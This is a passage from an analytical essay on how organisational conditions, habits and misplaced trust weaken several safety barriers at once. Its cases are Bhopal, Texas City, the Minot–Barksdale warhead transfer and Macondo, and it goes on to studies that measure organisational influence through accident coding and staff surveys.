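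Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Rethinking Bhopal* reproduces a list of the plant's safeguards that Union Carbide's director of health and safety gave at a press conference in March 1985. The table covers the main ones and adds the water spray and the shift crew. Most of the details of their condition come from Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), which summarises the company's investigation.

| Protection | Condition that night | Reason on record |
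|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration, to keep the MIC near 0°C | Off since June; the tank was at 15 to 20°C | None |
| High-temperature alarm, set at 11°C | Disconnected | None, but the tank was by then always warmer than 11°C |
| Mixing, so that samples represent the whole tank | Off since 19 October | None |
| Spare tank for contaminated MIC | No transfer to it in the company's timetable | None |
| Scrubber, to neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby; a supervisor started it by hand after the leak began | Production of MIC had stopped on 23 October |
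| Flare, to burn escaping gas | Out of service | Maintenance |
| Water spray | Workers aimed it at the scrubber, but gas kept escaping | Later accounts say the jets could not reach the top of the stack |
| Shift crew | The new shift took a pressure reading of 1.7 bar as normal | The reading was within limits; the operator may not have known that it had been 1.1 bar at 10:20 p.m. |

The table contains little about money. Critics usually explain the refrigeration shutdown as a way to save on running costs, and former workers and trade unions have blamed cuts to the plant's crews. The company's account, as summarised in 1985, mentions neither costs nor staffing. Shutting down the refrigeration was a choice, though, because Union Carbide's sister plant at Institute, West Virginia, never let its MIC rise above 5°C. According to an official finding quoted in Bhopal Medical Appeal's *The Crime of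 Union Carbide*, cold storage would have slowed the reaction and given the staff considerably more time to act.

Switching off the refrigeration also made the temperature alarm useless, since it would have sounded all day. Operators disconnected the alarm instead of resetting it to a higher temperature. The scrubber was also put on standby, because of a belief that the danger had ended with production, even though tonnes of MIC were still in the tanks. This belief is a shared organisational condition, but it could have arisen without a shortage of money.

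Some of the protections would probably have failed in any case. The supervisor started the scrubber's pumps, and although the flow meter showed no flow, later investigation suggested that the caustic soda was circulating. Gas still came out of the scrubber, most likely because it was too small. Engineers had designed it for the plant's normal emissions and for relieving pressure in the tanks, but about 20 tonnes an hour were now coming through. The flare may also have been too small, since its main job was to burn gases from other equipment. Better maintenance would have made both ready to run but would not have increased their capacity.

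### Bhopal: how a cheaper pipe led to water in the lines

The clearest cost cut at Bhopal dates from the plant's construction. Bloch and Vaughen (2024), in *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, trace its consequences using Union Carbide's reports and the Indian government scientists' 1985 report.

Union Carbide's standard called for stainless steel wherever MIC flowed. To save money, the Indian subsidiary built the tanks' vent pipes and valves from carbon steel, which rusts. Rust makes MIC turn into a solid called trimer, which blocks pipes and stops valves from closing properly. The engineers justified the substitution by arguing that a constant flow of dry nitrogen through the vents would keep out moist air and prevent rust.

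Then the pumps that transferred MIC out of the tanks proved unreliable. Operators began to push the liquid out with nitrogen pressure instead, which required closing the vent valve. That interrupted the nitrogen flow, so the vents rusted and trimer formed. Staff cleared the trimer by washing the pipes with water. This routinely put water into pipework connected to the MIC tanks, although MIC reacts violently with water and the valves that should have kept them apart were prone to leak.

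The saving on steel therefore helped to create the hazard and also weakened a layer of protection against it, by damaging the valves that isolated the tank. Blocked vents probably also upset the distillation column that fed the tank, which let in far more chloroform than the specification allowed. The chloroform broke down in the heat and corroded the steel, and the resulting iron salts sped up the reaction. No single step looks reckless, and only the saving on steel was a budget cut in the ordinary sense.

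Shared hardware, rather than budget cuts, may explain some of the holes. The Bhopal Medical Appeal (2019), a charity for the survivors, published a hazard analysis that concluded that the failure of one MIC circulation pump would defeat seven safeguards. The pump sent the liquid through the refrigeration unit's heat exchangers, so without it the tank would warm up however much was spent on refrigeration. A conventional common-cause analysis could have found this kind of dependency. The pump may have failed through lack of maintenance, but that is a guess.

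### The sabotage account

In its 1985 report, Union Carbide described two ways the water could have entered the tank. Someone could have connected a water supply to the nitrogen line, by accident or on purpose, or water could have leaked from nearby pipes that workers were washing. The workers had not inserted slip plates, the metal discs that normally seal off a line during washing. The company later concluded that the cause was sabotage. In 1988 Ashok Kalelkar of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little argued in a paper prepared with Union Carbide that washing water could not have reached the tank and that a disgruntled employee had connected a hose to it.

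Bloch and Vaughen offer an innocent explanation for a direct connection. The tank had failed to hold pressure since late October, probably because trimer was keeping its vent valve open, and the plant could not use the MIC inside until someone cleaned the valve. If a worker flushed it with water, and the next valve along was leaking for the same reason, the water would have run into the tank. This reconstruction fits the known condition of the pipes, but Bloch and Vaughen cite no witness to the flushing. Union Carbide's evidence is also weakened by a delay in interviewing the people involved, which its director of health and safety acknowledged in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster*. IChemE's database still leaves the question open.

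The dispute over sabotage gets more attention than it deserves in a study of shared weaknesses. Sabotage would explain how the hazard arose, but not why the refrigeration was off, the alarm disconnected and the flare dismantled. Defence in depth is meant to cope with initiating events that nobody foresaw, including malicious ones.

### Would the layers have failed anyway?

Texas City was dangerous before the 1999 budget cuts. Twenty-three workers had died there in the 30 years before the explosion. The blowdown drum had never had a flare, and the Board counted eight serious incidents involving it between 1994 and 2004, the first under Amoco. Most startups of the unit had produced high liquid levels in the tower. A sceptic could therefore argue that each failed layer might well have failed on an ordinary budget.

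Even if each layer would probably have failed without the cuts, the cuts may still be responsible for the disaster. Suppose the cuts made three layers (say the instruments, the operator and the supervisor) each 1.5 times as likely to fail, and that the layers fail independently at any given level of funding. Then two-thirds of each layer's failures would have happened without the cuts. But the probability of all three failing together rises by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4, so only about 30 per cent of the triple failures would have happened without the cuts. The drum does not enter into this calculation because it was open to the air both before and after the cuts. An investigator who considers separately whether the cuts made each layer fail will therefore tend to underestimate their effect.

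BP gave its 25 per cent target to refinery managers across the company, but no other BP refinery had a disaster on this scale in the following years. Those uneventful years are weak evidence that cuts are harmless. If the cuts had raised the annual probability of such a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 at each of ten refineries, there would still have been a 55 per cent chance that all ten would get through six years safely. The single disaster is also weaker evidence that cuts are dangerous than it seems. At least one disaster was nearly eight times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, which would be substantial evidence if somebody had chosen the ten refineries in advance. But people examined BP's budgets because a refinery had exploded, and this selection problem affects most studies of accidents.

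The refineries also responded differently to the target. One manager thought a 25 per cent cut unsafe after years of earlier reductions and refused to carry it out in full. BP's Cherry Point refinery in Washington State had the simulators that Texas City lacked. *Baker Panel Report Blasts BP* (2007) quotes the Baker panel's finding that some of BP's five American refineries promoted process safety far more effectively than others, but that all five had serious problems with safety culture. This evidence suggests that a cut from head office makes holes more likely but does not determine where they appear, and that local managers have some power to prevent them.

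Other units at Texas City provide better evidence because they had the same management but different equipment. In March 2004, a year before the explosion, a pipe ruptured in the Ultraformer 4 unit and caused a fire that did $30 million of damage. In 2003, an inspector had recommended examining the pipework, but nobody did. Workers found a thinning pipe during the next turnaround, and the refinery restarted the unit without repairing the pipe. Two other serious equipment failures followed within five months of the explosion. The tower and the pipe were physically unrelated, but in both cases staff knew of a defect and started the unit anyway.

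Bhopal can be compared with the plant at Institute, where water had also got into MIC several times. Workers there had handled it "with little or no problem", according to an internal Union Carbide report described by the Los Angeles Times (1985). The comparison is only suggestive, because the contamination at Institute may have been much smaller. The report's writers feared that these successes had made the workers overconfident, and concluded that Institute could also have a serious accident.

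Some layers held. Bhopal's tank stayed intact, although the pressure inside must have averaged about 13 bar for two hours and its safety valve was set to open at 3.8 bar. At Texas City the relief valves opened close to their set pressures and kept the tower from bursting. These mechanical devices needed no operator, training or decision on the day, which fits the idea that cuts in running costs affect people and upkeep first. At both plants, the valves protected the vessel by releasing its contents, so the safety of everyone nearby depended on the scrubber, the flare and the blowdown drum.

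## Training, habits and misplaced trust between layers

Several checks can fail at once even in a hospital with plenty of money and staff. If every nurse learned the final check from a colleague who read out the patient's name but never looked at the knee, they will probably all skip that step. Misplaced trust can also weaken checks. A surgeon who sees a label on the X-ray may assume that somebody has already confirmed which knee is injured, and ask the patient fewer questions.

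Shared habits and misplaced trust both contributed to an August 2007 incident in which the US Air Force unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana. Misplaced trust was also important in the 2010 blowout of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico.

### Minot–Barksdale: the wrong missiles

The Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where it was collecting them for eventual elimination. Crews at Minot replaced the nuclear warheads with inert payloads. A B-52 bomber then carried 12 missiles at a time, six on a pylon under each wing. Missiles with and without warheads look the same from outside, and the rules allowed crews to keep both kinds in one building. To tell them apart, someone had to shine a flashlight through a small window in the casing and read the label.

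The first mistake was in the schedule. Minot's munitions staff had replaced one of the two pylons planned for the flight with another whose components were closer to their expiry dates. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), they entered the change in the movement plan but not in the informal slides they used for daily work, which a very junior airman prepared. Major General Douglas Raaberg, in *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, found that the whole squadron worked from the slides and ignored its own signed weekly schedule. Supervisors reused the old slides a week later, and the original pylon, still fitted with nuclear warheads, ended up on the base's official schedule. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* (2017) reports the reverse, that the change was on the slides but missing from the official schedule.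 Either way, the crew that came for the missiles believed it was collecting inert ones. Raaberg wrote that those in charge of scheduling "trusted each other, but never verified" what they heard.

Several people should then have caught the error. The table traces the pylon's path from its shelter to take-off. The details come mainly from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon* (2007) and from the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008).

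| Who should have checked | Required check | What they did | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew opening the shelter, about 8 a.m. on 29 August | Verify the payload of every missile inside | Did not examine all the pylons | Crews had got used to doing this 45-minute check while others prepared the move |
| Tow crew | Verify the payload, then attach the trailer | Attached it during the inspection and did not verify | The same habit |
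| Munitions control centre, about 9:25 a.m. | Look up the pylon in a database | Did not look it up | The person responsible had no training in the program |
| Crew chief at the aircraft | Verify the payloads before accepting them | Did not verify them | None specific to the crew chief |
| Radar navigator, the next morning | Check all 12 missiles | Checked one, on the pylon with inert payloads | Said that the training had covered only a spot check |
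| Aircraft commander | Make sure of the navigator's check and log it | Did neither | None |

Staff missed other chances to catch the error. Arms Control Wonk's *Minot AFB Investigation, meet FOIA*, which summarises Raaberg's findings, reports that the correctly prepared pylon carried paper signs and the other did not. Nobody noticed the difference. A deputy maintenance chief noticed that the pylon's number was wrong but did not tell his supervisor. The article is also the source for the account of the untrained person in the control centre.

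The mistaken belief also disabled a sound layer, the extra guards that the Air Force puts around an aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons. A general confirmed to the senators that Minot had posted none while the bomber stood there overnight. At Barksdale it stood for about nine hours without a special guard. The guards were absent because nobody had a reason to send for them, not because they were careless or badly trained. The bomber's crew, also unaware of the warheads, could have dropped the missiles in an emergency to save weight.

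An airman unloading the bomber at Barksdale discovered the error on the evening of 30 August, when he shone a flashlight through one of the windows. He and his colleagues had expected a routine job with inert missiles. The people at Minot had expected the same, so that expectation cannot fully explain why they did not look.

### Carelessness or habit

The Air Force initially described the transfer as an isolated incident involving a limited number of airmen. In the Senate hearing, Raaberg said about 25 people had failed in a duty. Roughly ten of them handled or checked the missiles, and 10 to 15 worked on the schedule.

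The Defense Science Board also interviewed crews that had no part in the incident, and their answers suggest that the problem was more widespread. Some did not take the instruction to "verify" the payload to mean a physical check. There was also confusion about whether the nuclear procedures applied to missiles with inert payloads, though the checklist made no distinction. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that members of the navigator's squadron at Barksdale agreed that it had developed a culture of spot checks, although they thought a proper spot check should include both pylons.

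Procedures at Minot had also weakened over time. Crews had once marked inert missiles with placards on several sides and orange cones around the pylon, but by 2007 they used a sheet of paper. Earlier crews had also signed for bomber weapons by serial number whenever the weapons changed hands. The Air Force had dropped this practice for bomber weapons but kept it for the warheads of its land-based missiles, because those routinely leave the base.

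An isolated lapse is also unlikely. If five teams each skipped their check once in 100 flights, independently of each other, all five would skip it on the same flight once in 10 billion. More likely, skipping checks had become common, which would have done no harm as long as the payloads were inert. In that case, most of the layers had stopped working some time before the incident, and a scheduling mistake was enough to cause it. This is an inference from a single flight, without a count of skipped checks.

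Trust between co-workers made matters worse. One airman checked the first pylon properly, then turned to the second, where he could see nobody with a flashlight. He asked a co-worker standing beside it whether it was "good to go", and accepted the co-worker's assurance that it was instead of checking it himself.

### Less attention to nuclear weapons

The Defense Science Board traced these habits to a decline in attention to nuclear weapons since the end of the Cold War. In 1990 a four-star general had led a command devoted to strategic nuclear forces. By 2007 the most senior people working mainly on nuclear matters were colonels, navy captains or mid-level civil servants. B-52 crews and weapons handlers typically estimated they spent 5 to 20 per cent of their time on the nuclear mission. New crews received one simulator session on it and no flights, and their instructors were not qualified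 for nuclear operations. The instructor pilot on the flight from Minot had recently graduated with distinction from the Air Force's weapons school, but she had never touched a nuclear weapon.

This decline reduced the aircrew's training, allowed the munitions crews to simplify their procedures and left no headquarters above the base with a strong interest in either. The Board thought most of the organisational changes behind the decline were made for good reasons, so Reason would have called the result a latent condition rather than a latent failure.

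The missile and submarine forces, by comparison, kept their focus on nuclear weapons, and the missile force kept its signed handovers. But attention alone did not guarantee safety, since in 2006 the military mistakenly sent nuclear missile parts to Taiwan. Air & Space Forces Magazine blames that error largely on the Defense Logistics Agency, which is not part of the Air Force.

A second panel, the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, chaired by the former defence secretary James Schlesinger, was harsher. Its report, *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* (2008), found that the Air Force's commitment to the nuclear mission had declined dramatically and that it had cut nuclear training and education almost to nothing. The report attributed this to "conscious budget decisions" as well as inattention. The Air Force had also chosen to fly the missiles to Barksdale instead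 of sending them by road, partly because this saved $1.6 million and 27,600 hours of work. But the link from these savings to the unused flashlight is much weaker than the link from BP's budget to its training department, because the Barksdale crew did the check under the same Air Force budgets.

Inspections could have revealed the new habits, but Minot usually did well in them. In answer to a senator's question, the Air Force said that inspectors had scheduled some visits as much as 18 months ahead, which allowed commanders to choose their best people and equipment. The inspectors therefore saw crews on their best behaviour. The Board also found that inspections demanded little of a unit, sometimes requiring it to prepare only one aircraft for a nuclear mission.

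### Macondo: belief in the cement

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from the Macondo well and exploded on the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*, killing 11 people. The well's layers of defence included cement at the bottom, tests of the cement, a column of heavy drilling mud, a crew watching for signs of a leak, and a blowout preventer (a stack of valves on the seabed that could close the well).

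The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues in *Disastrous Decisions* (2012) that the failures of these layers were linked, because the engineers' belief that the cement had sealed the well influenced the decision not to measure the cement, the reading of a pressure test and the monitoring of the well. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), an essay defending the Swiss cheese model, he cites this part of the book as an example of how the collapse of one barrier can cause the rest to collapse.

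The belief arose early that morning, when the contractor Halliburton finished pumping the cement. The well had returned as much fluid as went in, which engineers call full returns. Full returns indicate that cement has not leaked into the surrounding rock, but they do not show that it has set properly or filled the gap around the steel pipe. BP had a team on the rig to check this with an acoustic measurement called a cement evaluation log. But BP's criteria called for the log only if there were signs of trouble during pumping, so the company sent the team home. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, the presidential inquiry, wrote in *Deep Water* (2011) that BP should not have relied on full returns alone. Skipping the log at that stage was not unusual, though, because many operators ran such logs only when they returned to prepare a well for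 production.

The pressure test that followed should have exposed the faulty cement. The crew lowered the pressure in the well below that of the oil and gas in the rock. If the cement had been sound, nothing would have flowed in and the pressure would have stayed at zero. Each time the crew let the pressure in the drill pipe fall, it rose again, finally to 1,400 pounds per square inch. A supervisor on the rig attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud above a rubber seal pressed down on the fluid below it. The crew then measured the pressure in a second pipe, the kill line, found none, and accepted the result. The two pipes led to the same space, so they should have shown the same pressure. The commission found no expert who thought the bladder effect could explain the difference.

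Hopkins attributes this partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. People who thought the cement was good had a reason to look for a harmless explanation of the pressure. But neither BP nor the government had a standard procedure for carrying out or interpreting the test, so a more sceptical crew might also have misread it. The commission also criticised the companies for compartmentalising information, which left the people judging the test unaware of some of the reasons to doubt the cement.

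The accepted test then gave the crew confidence in the well. From about 8 p.m. they replaced heavy mud with seawater, which removed the weight holding back the oil and gas. The pressure in the drill pipe began to rise at about 9 p.m., when it should have been falling, and continued to rise when the crew stopped the pumps for several minutes. Nobody acted on these signs until mud came up onto the rig floor some 40 minutes later. The crew then closed part of the blowout preventer, but gas was already above it in the pipe leading to the rig.

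The evidence for this last step is weaker. Several of the people watching the well died, so their beliefs have to be inferred from their actions. The crew was also doing other work, such as moving mud between tanks, that made the volume of fluid hard to track, and it sent some of the returning fluid overboard, bypassing a flow meter. These activities could have hidden the leak even from a crew that was still suspicious, but a crew also accepts them more readily when it thinks the danger has passed.

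Macondo was under financial pressure because the well was over budget and behind schedule, but an engineer with no interest in saving money could have made the same inference from full returns.

### Sagan: how more protection can mean less safety

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, gave a more general account of these effects in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He wrote it when American officials were considering extra guards for nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Defence in depth uses redundancy, which means having more people or parts than the task strictly needs. Sagan argued that redundancy can backfire through common-mode error, shirking and overcompensation.

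He used *common-mode error* to mean a failure that an added component can cause and the others do not stop. A guard who sells his services to thieves knows the alarms and the routes, and his colleagues trust him. In an invented example, thieves attack a site in one year out of 100, each guard independently fails to stop them one time in ten, and each guard has one chance in 100,000 per year of stealing the material himself. The annual probability of a theft is then about 1,010 in a million with one guard, 120 with two, 40 with three, 41 with four and 50 with five. In general, each extra guard reduces the risk from outsiders by less than the one before, while the risk from insiders keeps growing.

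*Shirking* occurs when people do less because they expect others to do the work. John Darley and Bibb Latané measured a similar effect in a 1968 experiment. Each subject sat alone in a room and heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear it, 85 per cent went for help before it ended. The share fell to 62 per cent among those who believed one other person was listening, and to 31 per cent among those who believed four others were.

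At these rates, adding people would make little difference. If people in a real group acted independently, the chance that at least one would go for help would be about 86 per cent with two people and 84 per cent with five. Adding people makes things worse only if each person relaxes more than that. By the same calculation, if one hospital check misses 5 per cent of errors, adding a second increases the risk only if each then misses more than about 22 per cent.

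*Overcompensation* means that people take greater risks because they feel protected. The economist Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 that American drivers had cancelled out the benefit of compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously. Later researchers mostly found that drivers offset a smaller part of the benefit or none of it. At Macondo, the blowout preventer may have made it easier to accept an odd test result, but there is little direct evidence that anyone reasoned this way.

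Sagan argues mainly from mechanisms and examples and does not measure how often extra layers do harm. Accidents in which a safeguard backfired can be found, but the accidents that the same kind of safeguard prevented mostly leave no record. At Minot, the number of checks probably made it easier to skip any one of them, but an additional check at Barksdale revealed the mistake. Sagan did not conclude that redundancy always fails, and nothing here suggests that the Air Force should have had fewer checks.

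Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board* that the Board reviewed the Air Force's nuclear units again three and a half years after the incident. It found progress and remaining problems, and it recommended fewer inspections.

### When one failure helps to cause the next

In the probability model used above, the failure of one check is a sign that the hospital is in a poor state but does not affect the next check. With misplaced trust, however, wrongly approving a case at one check makes staff less careful at the next.

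Even in a hospital that is always well run, trust between checks can let through many more errors than separate tests of those checks would suggest. Suppose there are four checks, and each misses 5 per cent of errors when the person doing it knows nothing about the other checks, but 50 per cent when that person knows that an earlier check has approved the case. The first check misses an error with probability 0.05 and each of the other three then misses it with probability 0.5, so all four miss it with probability 0.05 × 0.5³ = 0.00625, or one in 160. An analyst who tested the checks separately and multiplied the results would get 0.05⁴, which is a thousand times lower.

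To detect this misplaced trust, an auditor would have to send each checker a wrong case that already carries colleagues' signatures. Planting errors without the usual approvals would not reveal it, nor would comparing months, because performance does not vary from month to month.

Trust also has a different remedy, which is to hide the earlier approvals from the last checker. In the hospital, that person would again miss 5 per cent of errors, and the probability that all four checks fail would drop to a tenth of its previous value, 0.000625. Hiding the approvals would not help if the only link between the checks were a shared shortage of staff. The drawback is that checkers sometimes need earlier results to do their work. The Macondo crew, for example, needed to know more about the cement, in particular how weak the evidence for it was.

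Shared habits are closer to the shared organisational state, but they can persist for years without changing. If crews always skip most of a check, its failure rate stays high, and the failures of several such checks may be independent. The analyst's error is then to assume that crews carry out the checks as written. Comparing one period with another will not expose such a habit, but unannounced observation or a comparison with another base might.

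The Defense Science Board recommended that the Air Force bring back signed handovers with serial numbers. Copying a serial number requires a person to go up to the missile, so this check is harder to replace with a question to a colleague. But people can also sign out of habit, as the falsely initialled alarm form at Texas City showed.

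## Measuring the influence of organisation on barrier failure

Texas City and Minot show that one organisation's decisions and habits can weaken several safeguards, but a few accidents cannot show how much this adds to the risk elsewhere. Measuring that directly would require records of how often several different barriers fail at many organisations, and a separate measure of how well each organisation is run. Most researchers have had less data. Accident reports describe the organisation but leave out the days when nothing went wrong. Staff surveys cover ordinary days, but researchers usually compare them with injuries instead of barrier failures. Engineers who needed a number for a risk assessment have relied on expert judgement.

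### Coding accident reports

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is a checklist for sorting the causes in an accident report. Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell developed it from Reason's 1990 model for the US military. Lv, Yang and colleagues, in *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) Applications in Transportation Human Factors*, describe it as one of the most widely adopted frameworks for analysing accidents.

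HFACS has 18 categories on four levels. The lowest level, unsafe acts, includes poor decisions, slips and rule violations. The second covers preconditions such as fatigue, distraction and poor teamwork in the cockpit. The third, unsafe supervision, includes failing to correct a known problem. The top level, organisational influences, consists of resource management, organisational climate and organisational process. Organisational process covers schedules, quotas, procedures and oversight. A coder reads the report and marks each category as present or absent.

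Most of these categories are not defensive layers in the sense used here. An association between two levels shows that weaknesses at the top tend to accompany errors at the bottom, but not that several barriers failed together.

Li and Harris (2006), in *Pilot error and its relationship with higher organizational levels*, applied HFACS to 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force between 1978 and 2002. They found that pilots' errors were associated with weaknesses at all three higher levels of the framework. They concluded that poor decisions by senior commanders affected supervision, which created the preconditions for pilots' errors. In *Breaking the chain*, a second paper on the same accidents, Li and Harris name organisational process, inadequate supervision and cockpit teamwork among the areas with the strongest and most numerous links to organisational influences.

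The coding was fairly consistent. An instructor pilot and an aviation psychologist trained together for ten hours, practised on two years of accidents and then coded every report separately (Li and Harris, 2013, *Identifying Training Deficiencies in Military Pilots*). The earlier *HFACS analysis of ROC air force aviation accidents* reports a kappa between 0.44 and 0.83 for their agreement, depending on the category. Kappa is 0 when two coders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. But both coders worked from the same reports, so their agreement cannot show whether the investigators had found the right causes.

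The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) tried a similar analysis on 2,025 civil accidents from 1993 to 2003. Its *Evaluation of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2010) added a group for outside influences, such as the regulator, airports and maintenance firms. The two sets of records look very different.

| Level | Share of codes, Taiwan's air force (1,762 codes) | Share of codes, Australian civil aviation (3,547 codes) |
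|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | 41% | 57% |
| Preconditions | 31% | 35% |
| Unsafe supervision | 13% | 3% |
| Organisational influences | 15% | 0.5% |
| Outside influences | Not used | 5% |

Organisational influences make up about 30 times as large a share of the codes in Taiwan as in Australia. Some of that difference must be real, because an air force does its own supervision, training and maintenance, while many of the Australian pilots flew small private aircraft. Some of it comes from the investigations, because the ATSB did not investigate every accident reported to it and its reports on small aircraft seldom went beyond preconditions. *Human error and commercial aviation accidents* (2006) also reports few supervisory and organisational causes in American airline and commuter accidents. A low count of organisational causes may mean that the organisation was sound or that nobody examined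 it.

### What the Australian study found

The ATSB used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of one factor change when another is present. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The odds of inadequate supervision were 19 times as high when the coders also recorded a problem with organisational process. The confidence interval is wide, from 5 to 71, because they recorded such problems only 16 times.

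The model explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in supervision, despite the ratio of 19. The coders recorded inadequate supervision 87 times, and at least 71 of those cases had no recorded problem with organisational process. An organisational weakness may strongly predict failures at the levels below where it occurs, yet account for few of them overall.

Inadequate supervision is the closest thing in these data to a shared condition. When it was present, the odds of four preconditions were between 5 and 9 times higher: poor teamwork, adverse mental states, pilots facing demands beyond their abilities, and badly designed equipment. The odds of a slip or a lapse in basic flying skill were 11 times higher. Inadequate supervision therefore predicted several kinds of weakness, as expected from Reason's fourth hypothesis.

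However, the ATSB found no significant associations among the preconditions themselves. If poor supervision were a common and powerful cause of all four, they should have occurred together more often than by chance. Supervision problems were probably too rare in the records to produce a detectable link between preconditions that coders recorded hundreds of times.

The ATSB reproduced seven of the 11 links between levels that Li and Harris had reported. It could not test three others because the categories involved had too few Australian cases, and it did not find the remaining link, between cockpit teamwork and slips. This is a good result for two such different groups of pilots. The ATSB nevertheless judged HFACS a poor predictor at its upper levels, where the models explained 2 to 8 per cent of the variation, compared with 18 to 31 per cent for individual unsafe acts. Li and Harris had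 not published a comparable figure.

### Why accident records mislead

An accident report mentions a weak organisation only if the weakness contributed to the accident. The ATSB points out that such weaknesses are present far more often, and that people usually cope with them. In the hospital model, nearly all the operations on the wrong knee take place while the hospital is in its poor state. This is strong evidence that the state matters, but only because the hospital is in that state a tenth of the time. If it were always in a poor state, the accident reports would look the same but would not be evidence that the state matters. The Taiwanese and Australian data leave out flights that landed safely, so they can't show how common organisational weaknesses are on those flights.

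Differences in how thoroughly accidents are investigated can create associations where none exist. Suppose investigators study half of all accidents closely and the other half briefly. In the close studies they find a management problem in 20 per cent of cases and poor teamwork in 20 per cent. In the brief ones they find each in only 2 per cent. Within each half, the two findings are independent. When a researcher pools the reports, however, the odds of poor teamwork are twice as high in accidents with a management problem. The depth of the investigation acts as a hidden state, much as the hospital's staffing does.

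Accident-only samples can also hide or reverse a real association. In the Australian records, the odds that a pilot had made a slip were about one-ninth as high when there was a maintenance problem. Maintenance problems don't prevent slips, but every accident has some cause, and an engine failure can cause one without any pilot error. Two unrelated weaknesses that can each cause an accident will therefore seem negatively associated in a sample of accidents.

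The influence of organisation on barrier failure is hardest to measure in the kind of accident that the Swiss cheese model describes. If harm occurs only when every layer fails, accident records contain no cases in which a layer held, so they can't show whether the failures of different layers are correlated. Near-miss reports are more useful because they include cases in which one layer failed and another held, but people choose which near misses to report, so the reports may not be representative.

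### Surveys of nuclear plant staff

A survey can cover well-run organisations as well as those that have had a disaster. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, used one to study *safety culture*, the shared beliefs, values and attitudes that help to keep an organisation's operations safe. In the summer of 2010 the survey covered staff at 63 American nuclear sites, 97 per cent of those operating. Operators, maintenance workers, engineers, guards and others gave 2,876 usable responses, about 46 per site, rating statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a seven-point scale.

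Morrow and colleagues averaged the answers for each site and compared the averages with data from the NRC and the industry's own institute for 2010 and 2011. A negative correlation means sites with better scores had fewer problems.

| Measure of performance | Correlation with survey score, 2010 | Correlation with survey score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
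| Inspection findings about identifying and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Impurities in the plant's water systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Safety concerns that staff reported to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Injuries serious enough to restrict or stop work | 0.01 | −0.25 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. A single score for the organisation is related to water chemistry, reactor shutdowns and the handling of known problems. These are largely the work of different departments, so the pattern is what one would expect of a shared condition. Injuries do not follow this pattern, so a company that judged its safety by lost-time accidents would have learned little about the rest of the plant.

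The correlations are moderate, but a rough calculation shows how they might affect several layers together. In 2010 the sites averaged 1.05 unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, with a standard deviation of 1.27. With a correlation of −0.37, a site one standard deviation below the average survey score would have had about 0.47 more shutdowns than average, an increase of 45 per cent. If the failure rates of four barriers varied with safety culture in that proportion but were otherwise independent, and the scores were normally distributed, all four would fail together about 2.3 times as often as the product of their average failure rates suggests. Correcting for the imprecision of the survey raises the factor to about 3.

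That is well short of the factor of 92 in the hospital model, where the failure rate of each check rises from 5 to 55 per cent when conditions are poor. The nuclear figure is probably too low for other organisations, because one regulator oversees all the American plants and no site in the sample was in nearly as bad a condition as Texas City. An annual average also hides bad months. Still, the figure suggests that a large multiplier requires an organisation whose condition varies a great deal, and such variation should not be assumed.

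A more basic weakness of the calculation is that an unplanned shutdown, though a sign of trouble, is a barrier that worked. Morrow and colleagues had no data on whether emergency pumps or alarms failed when tested.

A survey also measures only what staff notice. It would not have picked up the old belief at Minot that a sheet of paper was enough to mark inert missiles. People who share a bad habit may honestly report that everybody follows the rules. In the nuclear survey, statements about personal responsibility scored 6.54 out of 7 and were the least related to performance.

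It is uncertain whether culture caused the results. Staff at a plant with many breakdowns may come to think less of its management, so the influence may run in the other direction. Some of the performance measures also depend on the judgement of inspectors, who may look harder at plants whose culture they dislike. Morrow and colleagues described their findings as exploratory and wrote that the data could not establish cause.

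Their follow-up analysis shows how easily such data can overstate the influence of culture. Nine aspects of culture together explained between 23 and 52 per cent of the variation in most 2010 measures. With nine predictors and 63 sites, some of that fit would arise by chance, and the standard correction lowers the range to between 10 and 43 per cent. For the following year, the corrected figure is 15 per cent or less for every measure except the number of concerns reported to the NRC, where it is 39 per cent.

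Studies in other industries found correlations of similar size. Morrow and colleagues cite three reviews in which the correlation between safety culture and accidents or injuries ranged from −0.22 to −0.39. The correlation with safe behaviour was stronger, between 0.43 and 0.61, but employees in those studies reported their own behaviour and may have wanted their answers about it to look consistent with their answers about safety culture.

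Evidence from offshore platforms is more limited. A 2003 study by Kathryn Mearns and colleagues, which Morrow and colleagues summarise, compared safety climate (roughly, what staff think of safety at the time of a survey) with accident rates on 13 oil and gas installations. Installations with a better climate tended to have fewer accidents, but the correlations were not statistically significant. With 13 installations, a correlation must exceed about 0.55 to be significant, so an effect as strong as the one in the nuclear plants would probably not have reached significance.

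### Measuring causes instead of opinions

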